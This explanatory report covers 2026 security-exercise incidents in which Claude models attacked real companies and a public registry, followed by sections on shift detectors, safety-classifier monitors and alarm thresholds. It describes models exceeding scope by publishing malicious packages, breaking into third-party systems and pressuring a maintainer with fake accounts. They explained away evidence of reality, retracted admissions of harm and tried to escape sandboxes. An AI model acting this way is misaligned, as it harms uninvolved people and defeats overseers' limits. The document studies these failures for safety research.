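A model that mistakes real systems for a simulation can harm people who have nothing to do with its task. Claude models did so in the security exercises that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The prompt wrongly stated that they had no internet access, so they could learn otherwise only from what they came across during the run.

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a test network to retrieve hidden data, the flag. The prompts set no limits on where to look for it. In each run, one model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

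### How each model responded to signs of reality

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name inside a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. This happened in four runs. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the company's system was real, but this never led it to stop. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user records, deleted an account and gave up only when the system no longer responded.

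Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software, to try to reach its fictional target. Early in the run it noted that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities behind the websites' security certificates, which were genuine, and because it took the date of 2026 as proof that someone had staged the environment. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Mythos 5 assumed these systems were scripted parts of the simulation and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's live database.

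The argument from the date is an example of how one outdated default can support another. A model that allowed for the time between training and use would have expected a real computer to show a 2026 date.

The third model, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down. It used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It mistook neighbouring systems for other contestants' targets and broke into one. More than 450 actions after starting that attack, it recognised a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

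The fourth was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in January 2026. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command did not work. It tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it entered a third party's machine, which it took for part of the exercise. It never called its surroundings simulated, and only 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that the machine belonged to someone unrelated.

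### Two explanations from the same company

In its report of 30 July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It said the prompt and the open connection had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. The company criticised how far Mythos 5 went, but was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped without being prompted.

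In a longer assessment published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic was much less confident. It now thought it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It named two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing, and recklessness, which means continuing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

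If the models only held a false belief, a correct prompt and clearer evidence should be enough to prevent a repeat. But if their reasoning is biased towards finishing the task, they may explain away the clearer evidence too.

### How far three clues should move a model

Suppose a model starts with a 5% probability that the systems around it are real. It then meets three independent clues, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The prior odds of "real" are 1 to 19, so the new odds are

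(1/19) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 52.6

which is a probability of 98%. A model that trusts the prompt more and starts at 1% should still reach 91%. Clues with a common cause count for less, since a hundred replies from one website are not a hundred independent clues. Even so, a prior of this kind should yield fairly quickly. The false statement in the prompt can explain why the models began with the wrong belief, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 kept it for almost 1,900 actions.

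The calculation changes if the alternative to the real internet is a perfect replica of it. A replica would have the same certificates, websites and error messages, so each clue has a likelihood ratio near 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, clues don't change the probability of "real" at all. Even with a ratio of 1.1, three clues raise it from 5% to only 6.5%, and it takes 31 to reach 50%.

A careful reasoner can't dismiss the evidence this way, because a perfect replica of the internet is initially far less plausible than an ordinary simulation. Suppose the initial 95% is split into 94.9% for an ordinary simulation and 0.1% for a perfect replica. After the same three clues, the probability of the real internet is 96%, with about 2% each for the replica and the ordinary simulation. The model can keep believing it is in a simulation only if it moves the whole 95% to the replica once the clues have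 ruled out anything simpler.

A carried-over prior is only a wrong starting estimate, whereas rationalisation distorts how a model weighs new evidence. A model that is rationalising gives full weight to clues that would let it continue the task, but discounts clues that would require it to stop, or even treats them as signs of a good simulation.

Anthropic paused a replay of Mythos 5's run and asked the model for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. At that probability, continuing makes sense only if harming a real company is less than 19 times as bad as stopping an exercise unnecessarily. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, the model dismissed the figure as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Justifying that revision would have required evidence at least about 2.6 times as likely in a simulation as with a real target, but the question contained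 no evidence about the target.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the same question led it to withdraw the admission 56% of the time. It stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

### The same evidence in and out of context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system from what it saw, Anthropic showed each output from the run, without context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated only three outputs (1%) as evidence of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

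The gap between 79% and 1% does not by itself prove bias, because the copies had not read a prompt that denied internet access and so started from a different prior. A model with a strong prior can also reasonably call an output simulated while accepting that the output is weak evidence that it is real.

Those small pieces of evidence should add up, but Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked it about this. Soon after it decided to upload the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and later it was close to zero, although signs of the real internet kept accumulating. It then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, a step in which the software replaces a long history with a summary. A summary contains no new evidence about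 the outside world, but it may have removed some of the model's own arguments that it was in a simulation.

The answers also depended on who would read them. When the question came as a private note that no operator would see, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. The effect is modest, but a prior about the internet can't explain it, because whether a system is real does not depend on who reads the answer.

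For the research model, the comparison covered only the period when it was debating whether its internet was real. Separate copies judged 66% of its observations to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model itself labeled 31% as signs of a real system and 38% as signs of a simulation, and found most of the rest ambiguous. If every observation were equally strong, the model's own labels would weakly favor a simulation, while the copies' labels would clearly favor the real internet. When the researchers replayed the debate, the model decided on a simulation 75% of the time, so the original debate was not a chance result.

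Each time the researchers asked, the research model readily conceded that it had been at least partly biased. This is weak evidence of bias, because the researchers had already told it in the question that it was treating one kind of result as decisive and explaining the other kind away, and a model inclined to agree with its user would also have conceded.

### Stated beliefs that changed without changing the behaviour

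If a false belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should stop it. Anthropic tested this on Mythos 5 by editing the record of its run just before the model committed to uploading the package, then letting it continue for five turns. The edits made the outputs look more clearly real, for example by adding genuine certificate details. The model then noted in about 88% of continuations that the target might be real, up from 11%. It still acted outside its test network in about 45% of continuations, the same as before.

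A model could say that a system "might be real" after raising its estimate of that probability only from 1% to 10%. In a further test, the researchers added a line that identified the host as live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it searched for a simulated way to publish it instead. Unlike the earlier clues, the line explicitly denied that the host was a replica, which a certificate or a working website can't do.

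So Mythos 5's belief did matter, but the model would stop only when it was nearly certain of harm. This was reckless, because a modest probability of harm should have been enough.

Anthropic also looked for unspoken doubts in the model's internal activations. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, a tool that translates activations into plain language described the environment as real. The company treats this as inconclusive because the tool sometimes invents its descriptions.

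Independent experiments on another incident found the same disconnect between statements and behaviour. In that incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No hidden connection explains the mistake here, yet Mythos 5 again called the people it was targeting personas.

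Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited a summary of that run and let the model continue in a simulation of the run. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. With about four or more, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it attacked in every continuation. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 continuations.

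Mythos 5's reasons were often worthless as evidence. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file's likelihood ratio is close to 1. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 had been careless but unbiased, some of its errors would presumably have favoured the opposite conclusion.

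Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three Claude models.

### Different mistakes in the other two models

The research model's behaviour followed its beliefs more closely. It stopped its attack in every replay where Anthropic began its next reasoning passage with a statement that the company was real, and in none where the passage began with a statement that the internet was simulated. When it had only unambiguous evidence that the systems were real during its earlier debate, it attacked none of them, though it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. Of the four models, this one comes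 closest to having acted on a false belief, even if it reached that belief through a biased reading of the evidence.

The model's decision to stop had seemed encouraging in July, but it was unusual. When the researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company's name, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping after about 130 actions. If its choices were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

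Opus 4.7 answered 89% of the time that its target was a real company rather than a simulation, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. It assumed by default that anything reachable from the exercise network was part of the exercise. A registration record showing an established business therefore had almost no effect, lowering the rate at which the model acted against the company from 69% to 67%. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read without changing anything. A note from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

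A wrong default about permission doesn't fully excuse the attack. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 to assign probabilities, it gave an average of 25% to the company being real and unconnected to the exercise. At that probability, continuing makes sense only if attacking an unrelated company is less than three times as bad as stopping unnecessarily.

### Reminders that lose their effect

A rule about which systems are in scope applies whether the internet is real or simulated, so a prior about simulations doesn't explain why a model breaks it. Reminding a model of the rule is therefore a good way to measure how strongly the task itself pushes the model to continue.

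Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points close to harmful actions, inserting a user message stating that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. When the message came immediately before the model's next move, it stopped in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 55% with one of the model's own turns in between, 45% with two and 40% with three.

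Most of the loss came with the first turn, which doesn't look like steady forgetting. If every turn removed the same fraction of the effect, a drop from 90% to 55% after one turn would lead to about 21% after three. A likely reason is that in the intervening turns, the model carried on with the attack as if there were no reminder, which gave it a precedent to follow. The company suspects a momentum effect, in which a model continues partly because it has already been doing so. It saw the same pattern in the research model and in Opus 4.7.

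In a live run, a reminder that stops a model 90% of the time would seldom be needed for a third turn, so 40% is not the success rate of a timely warning. The fading probably matters more for rules in the opening prompt, which may be more than a thousand turns old by the time a model encounters an out-of-scope system. A team that relies on such rules could have the software repeat them immediately before any action that reaches a new system.

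The task's influence on the model also depends on whether the model can leave. The researchers gave the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty. It used the command in every replay within four turns of losing its target, and in 40% of replays within ten turns of the point where it had debated whether the internet was real. The command changes the consequences of admitting that the task has failed, without adding any evidence about the internet. The experiment did not measure whether the model also interpreted the evidence more fairly once it could leave, which would be the most direct test of motivated reasoning.

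### What training may have contributed

Anthropic suggests that training in simulated environments may have biased its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. The company found traces of this in Mythos 5's training records. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model justified a reckless, dishonest or destructive act by saying, correctly, that the website or application was fake. In one case it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox, a closed test environment.

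The behaviour became rarer as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently. The company found no single root cause, but it found that it helps to include training tasks that a real obstacle makes impossible, and to reward the model on them only for accepting failure. In simulated tests, graders scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version that started from the same partly trained model and received more of this training averaged about 2.8.

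Training a model to accept failure does not teach it how common simulations are. If the training still reduces biased reasoning, the model's tendency to push for completion was probably part of the cause. Anthropic had early versions of these training tasks while it was training Mythos 5, but released a version of the model trained without them, which its employees found more usable, and now considers that decision a mistake.

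### Newer models in a simulated version

To test more models, Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. In a separate set of coding tasks, it counted attempts to escape a sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
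|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 in the security exercise, but no better than several older models, so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier rather than part of a trend. The improvement is clearer for attempts to leave the sandbox.

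The company advises caution about all these rates. Another AI model ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Nobody knows how often models face impossible tasks with unclear permissions in real use. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. No amount of data would show whether the inference in these cases was justified or biased, because the models would make the same statement either way.

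Replaying the original incidents avoids part of that difficulty, because their outputs came from real systems. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time. But in replays from the point where the research model had turned to neighbouring systems, Opus 5 almost always proceeded. These replays lasted a single turn and began with another model's actions, so they are weak evidence of what either model would do from the start.

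Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has said it is in a simulation. The incidents are a good argument for this, since the same statement preceded attacks on real systems.

Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR had published no findings on these incidents by early December 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), relies solely on Anthropic's August risk report. The evidence about the incidents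 therefore still comes from Anthropic, which built the models.

### What the evaluators took for granted

None of the models could have reached a real organisation if the test machines had been isolated from the internet. Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither checked every route to the internet before the runs began. A connection test takes little effort and would have shown whether the machines were online, without any need to infer it from past exercises.

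The evaluators then passed their untested belief to the models as a fact. A prompt that made no claim about the internet would have left the models with a weaker prior, and one that listed the permitted systems would have made their beliefs about the internet matter less. The company thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the incidents, though the fading reminders make that less certain for very long runs. The risk was also higher because one fictional company shared its name with a live website, and because the command for abandoning a task failed in the run where a model needed it.

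The first search for incidents covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, but it missed a set of runs that also had a connection. The January incident came to light only in August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no further cases of similar severity.

Live monitoring could have caught the attacks even with the connection open. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on the 2026 AI testing incidents at several organisations: "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

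A monitor can also repeat the model's mistake. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning does not always help. The same monitor caught the research model's attack mainly because that model had described the harm in its reasoning, and would probably have missed the attack otherwise.

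## Detecting that the regime has changed

A simple connection test would have shown Anthropic that its test machines were online, but no such test exists for most regime changes. The operator of a safety filter can only infer from incoming cases whether the conditions the filter was set up for still hold. A shift detector automates this inference by comparing recent cases with older ones and raising an alarm when they differ more than they usually would by chance.

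### What a detector can measure

| What the detector measures | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Covariate shift, and label shift if it changes the mix of inputs | Concept shift with unchanged inputs |
| The classifier's internal states | Changes in the features that the classifier computes | The same, plus changes in features it ignores |
| Output scores | Changes that move the scores, including most label shifts | The same, plus changes that leave the mix of scores as it was |
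| Labelled outcomes | All three kinds of shift | Changes in cases that nobody labels |

Without labels, measuring inputs can catch more kinds of change than measuring scores, but most of what varies in a text has nothing to do with the task, and this variation can hide the change that matters. Measuring scores removes most of it.

No detector can find a concept shift without new labels if the distribution of inputs has stayed the same. A classifier computes its internal states and scores from the input alone, so their distribution also stays the same, and the detector raises alarms exactly as often as it would in a stable regime. For example, if coding requests stayed the same after a library replaced a function, a detector that monitors those requests would not detect the change.

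A small labelled sample can be enough to reveal a regime change. Suppose an operator's new rules reverse the right answer for 2% of the requests a filter handles. A random sample of 149 requests then has a 95% chance of containing at least one affected request (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.95). Labelling the sample under both the old and the new rules separates the affected requests from the filter's ordinary mistakes.

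### Comparing a recent window with the past

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of cases could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many versions of this test on image classifiers. The best one overall works as follows:

1. Set aside a reference sample of cases from the old regime, and collect a window of recent cases.
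2. Run the classifier on both sets and record its score for each class.
3. For each class, find the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the old scores and 25% of the recent ones are below 0.1, the gap at that point is 0.15.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.
5. Raise an alarm if that probability is below 5% divided by the number of classes. The division allows for the extra chances of a false alarm that come from testing several scores.

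Steps 3 and 4 are the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For a single score with 1,000 reference cases, the test triggers an alarm when the gap exceeds about 0.105 for a window of 200 cases, or about 0.197 for a window of 50. A gap of 0.15 would therefore trigger an alarm only in the larger window.

Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts by adding noise to images, rotating them or removing some examples of one class. The test detected 19% of the shifts from 10 new images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. Removing examples of one class, the only pure label shift, was among the hardest to detect. The test detected 7% of these shifts from 200 images and 70% from 10,000.

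Repeatedly running an ordinary test for regime change on a continuous stream of data makes a false alarm almost inevitable. With a 5% false-positive rate, testing 100 independent windows from a stable regime has a 99% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Later methods deal with this by treating detection as a series of bets. The detector starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and fixes each bet before the next score arrives, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. In a stable regime, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the detector runs. WATCH, a 2025 method in this family, also adapts to harmless covariate shift.

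These guarantees don't necessarily bring faster detection. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared a betting test with a sliding-window Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, using the same 500 reference scores for both. The window test took 27.5 cases on average to detect an abrupt change, and the betting test took 35.7. The guarantee also depends on using the exact old average score. In simulations on streams of 500 cases, estimating that average from 500 scores raised the false-alarm rate from below 1% to as much as 4.5%.

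### Adding up evidence one case at a time

A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. Suppose a filter normally flags 1% of requests, and its operator wants to know if the rate rises to 3%. Each flag is three times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10 to the total. Each request without a flag is slightly less likely at the higher rate and adds ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.02. The rule is

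new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 1.10 for a flag, or − 0.02 for no flag)

The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level, such as 5. A single flag has no lasting effect, because 54 requests without a flag cancel it. Five flags within 29 requests trigger an alarm.

The reset at zero prevents a long quiet period from delaying detection. Without it, the total would fall by about 92 over 10,000 requests at the normal rate, and the detector would need about 7,000 requests at the higher rate just to make up the loss.

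At a flag rate of 3%, the average change per request is

0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132

At that rate, the total reaches 5 after about 380 requests (5/0.0132). The true average is about 340, because the reset removes some of the downward steps.

A higher alarm level makes false alarms rarer but detection slower:

| Alarm level | Average delay once the rate is 3% | Average time between false alarms at 1% |
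|---|---|---|
| 3 | 190 requests | 2,700 requests |
| 5 | 340 requests | 23,000 requests |
| 7 | 490 requests | 170,000 requests |

Raising the level by 2 delays detection by about 150 requests and makes false alarms about eight times rarer. The extra delay is worth it unless every early case does serious harm.

This detector works well only for the kind of change its designer had in mind. If the flag rate rises but stays below about 1.8%, the total still tends to fall, so an alarm comes only by chance. Detecting a drop in the flag rate, which may mean the filter has begun to miss harmful requests, requires a separate total that counts in the other direction.

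CUSUM works best when a change is small but lasting. If 2% of the traffic is new and the rest is unchanged, the true gap between the old and new score distributions can't exceed 0.02. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would need at least 4,600 recent cases before a gap that size reached its alarm level. But if the filter flags all of the new traffic, the flag rate triples from 1% to 3%, which CUSUM detects in about 340 cases.

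In a simulation by Leong in which 12% of traffic had changed, CUSUM raised an alarm in every stream, after 88 cases on average. A window test on 100 scores raised one in only 55% of streams, after 1,421 cases. However, the simulated scores followed a simple bell curve, and results on realistic traffic were contradictory. When the harmless traffic came from several sources, CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run and hardly changed in another. Leong did not resolve the difference and does not claim that CUSUM is robust to such traffic.

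### Two monitors for safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment tested the window method on four safety classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five altered collections, such as paraphrased harmful requests or prompts in Singlish. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from the start of the stream.

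All 800 streams eventually triggered an alarm. Leong counted 694 of them (86.8%) as valid detections, meaning that the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change triggered no alarm. The average delay was about 40 cases with the smaller window and ranged from 24 to 94 across pairs of classifier and collection. False-alarm rates on stable streams of 500 cases were between 2% and 9.5%, although Leong had also used some of those cases to set the alarm levels.

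These results are for an easy problem, because the altered prompts were mostly harmful and the harmful share of traffic jumped from none to most. Leong points out that the experiment measured detection of a change in scores and did not test whether the classifiers had become less accurate.

The false alarms are more informative about ordinary use. When Leong drew harmless prompts from five sources instead of one, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm level on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The original alarm level was a default carried over from narrower traffic, the same kind of problem the monitor was meant to detect.

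After an alarm, Leong's system tried to adapt using conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one a chosen share of the time, here 90%. If the set contains both labels, or neither, the operator knows that the classifier can't settle on one. The system adjusted for the new traffic by giving more weight to old labelled cases that resembled it.

This adjustment failed for three of the four classifiers. Each case had hundreds or thousands of internal features, so the step that estimates resemblance separated old from new cases perfectly and gave every old case the same minimum weight, which left nothing to adjust. For Llama Guard on paraphrased requests, the sets contained the right label 17.5% of the time before the adjustment and 19% after it. Compressing the features to 32 dimensions helped on one collection, where Llama Guard's figure rose from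 55.5% to 88.5%. But the old cases were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful, so the method was correcting for a covariate shift when the labels had changed too.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built a monitor that reads a classifier's internal states. "Regime" in their title refers to the classifier's verdict, safe or unsafe. For each verdict, a small probe estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong according to the operator's written policy. CUSUM detectors then count how often the estimated probability of a correct verdict falls below 0.5 or 0.95. A harmful request that the classifier passes doesn't raise its block rate but may still raise the probe's estimate of error.

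Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm that were absent from the probes' training data. In each run, the share of traffic from the new category rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 cases. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5% and about 420 cases from the new category had arrived. It also raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 stable streams, within the 30% they had allowed.

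A window test on the classifier's scores also detected all 100 changes. It was slower, with a typical share of 13.4% at the alarm, but it had no false alarms in the 90 stable streams. A lower alarm threshold might have made it just as fast, so the comparison doesn't establish that internal states make a better alarm.

Sandoval and Topcu's labels came from one language model applying the policy, so its errors would affect both the probes and the test. The monitor also needs access to the classifier's internal states, which a company that rents a classifier through an online service usually lacks. Neither study tested a change that arose naturally in a live service.

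### When a shift matters

A detector measures how much the data differ, which is only loosely related to how much accuracy a model loses. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their detector correctly found the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The detector also found a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose split researchers had treated as random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which does not reduce accuracy.

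To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish new cases from old. They then tested the original classifier on the cases that looked most clearly new, which required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the sample. Because the test concentrates on the least familiar cases, it may exaggerate the overall loss of accuracy.

Harm that doesn't trigger an alarm is harder to study because nobody knows to look for it. Sandoval and Topcu found a possible example when they introduced new categories of harm one after another, adding each to the monitor's reference traffic after a successful repair. In two of five such sequences, a later category (fraud in one, material harm in the other) never triggered an alarm. The reference traffic already contained so much harmful material that the new category didn't change the monitored counts. Without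 an alarm there were no new labels, so it is unknown whether the classifier handled these cases well.

### People watching for a change

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how often real changes happen. If the flag rate in the CUSUM example really rises once in every 100,000 requests, an alarm level of 5 produces about four false alarms for each real one, so an alarm has a 19% chance of being real. With a level of 7, the chance is about 63%.

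People are poor at making this kind of allowance. In the experiments in Massey and Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts*, participants saw balls drawn from a mostly red urn, which might at some point be switched for a mostly blue one. They knew the mix of colors in each urn and the chance of a switch before each draw. Both greatly affect how likely it is that a switch has happened. After two blue balls in a row, that probability is 17% if the urns are 60% and 40% red and the chance of a switch is 5% per draw. It is 96% if the urns are 90% and 10% red and the chance of a switch is 20% per draw.

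Participants adjusted far too little for how likely the urn was to change and how informative each ball was. In one experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of each ball, and should have switched to blue once the blue urn became more likely than the red one. In the setting where a change was least likely and the balls were least informative, they first switched when the blue urn's probability was only 11% on average. In the setting where a change was most likely and the balls were most informative, they waited until it was 90%. Part of that delay is unavoidable, because a single blue ball in that setting can raise the probability from 20% to 69%, so even a perfect reasoner would often switch well above 50%.

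Practice helps only a little. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) had 240 students each complete 20 rounds in one setting, with feedback after each round. The pattern weakened modestly, and average performance did not improve overall, although it did improve in some settings with clear signals.

The cause of this pattern is less certain. Massey and Wu attribute it to inattention to the system behind the signals. A reviewer of *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, by Wang, Wu and Wu, suggested that participants may instead pull each probability they state towards the average for the whole experiment, which would mean they carry over a default prior about how often things change. The students in the 2025 experiment each saw only one setting, so they had no such average to learn, but they could have brought a default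 from elsewhere.

An evaluator watching a noisy dashboard for a stable service is likely to see changes that haven't happened. The risk of missing a real change is greatest just after a new model or policy goes live, when change is likely and a few clear failures may be enough to establish it. A CUSUM detector helps in both situations because its designer has to decide in advance how much each case will count.

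### What an alarm should trigger

Many alarms are false or harmless, so the first response should usually be to label new cases. Without labels, automatic recalibration can't distinguish a drop in harm from harm that is better disguised. Labeling a random sample shows how common each class is and how often the classifier is wrong, and labeling a few of the least familiar cases shows where it is failing. If the cases within each class look the same as before, correcting the scores for the new base rate is enough. New kinds of input may require retraining, and a change in the right answers also requires relabeling the calibration set.

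Some systems should pause while people collect the labels. If an alarm has a 19% chance of being real, pausing is worthwhile when continuing through a real change would do more than about four times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. That is easily true for an agent that might be attacking a real company, but probably not for a filter that might be slightly too strict.

Sandoval and Topcu tested a full procedure for responding to alarms. After each alarm, they labelled 300 cases, refitted the probes and checked the result on another 300. They accepted the repair if the system caught nearly as many violations as before the change without blocking many more harmless cases. Otherwise they labelled more cases, up to four batches of 300, before retraining the classifier. Of 100 episodes, 79 ended in an accepted repair, and the median across all 100 was 600 labels. But in 35 of those 79, the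 new probes caught no more violations than the old ones. The old probes may still have been working well enough, in which case the labels were useful mainly for showing that the shift was harmless.

Operators who wait for an alarm before responding can't correct a change that never triggers one. They can partly fill this gap by labelling a small random sample on a fixed schedule, which would also reveal a concept shift.

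## Alarm thresholds moved to new traffic

The method described earlier for setting a safety filter's threshold requires a base rate and a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. In practice, operators typically start with a maximum false-positive rate, such as 1% of harmless messages, and look for the score that meets it.

### From a budget to a threshold

The operator scores a sample of harmless prompts and picks the threshold that only the budgeted share of them exceeds. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this as

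threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless sample's scores

where α is the budget. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold is at about the tenth-highest score. The operator then freezes it and applies it to live traffic.

This procedure needs no harmful examples. The false-positive rate is measured only on harmless messages, so pure label shift doesn't change it. But it depends on which harmless messages people send. If a new group of users asks more questions about computer security, their harmless messages may score higher, and more of them will exceed the same threshold. Under this covariate shift, the threshold no longer keeps false positives within the budget.

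A sample can also be too small to pin down the rate even if the traffic never changes. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless messages needed:

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

Here p is the false-positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error. Keeping a 1% rate within a quarter of its value (0.75% to 1.25%) takes 6,400 harmless messages, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000.

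### A million messages

Small changes in the false-positive rate matter because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million messages are attacks, and a filter has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 90 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms (1% of the 999,900 harmless messages). Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 90/10,089, or about 0.9%.

If the actual false-positive rate is 6%, the filter raises 59,994 false alarms and its precision falls to 0.15%. At two minutes per alarm, review time grows from 336 hours to about 2,000. If reviewers can still check only 10,089 alarms and pick them at random, they will find about 15 attacks instead of 90. They would probably find more by checking the highest-scoring alarms first, but that amounts to raising the threshold.

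False alarms can also affect users directly. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, when activity meets certain thresholds, the company may temporarily limit access to a model during a review.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. By Berlin's rule, measuring a rate that low to within a quarter of its true value takes more than 640,000 harmless messages, so few operators can verify it.

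### Curated prompts and real users

Developers often set thresholds on curated prompts because these prompts are easy to obtain and known to be harmless. Tehabsim and colleagues tested how well such thresholds carry over to real users. They ran five jailbreak detectors, which flag prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, on four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four of the detectors use the model's internal states or gradients, and the fifth measures how unusual the text is.

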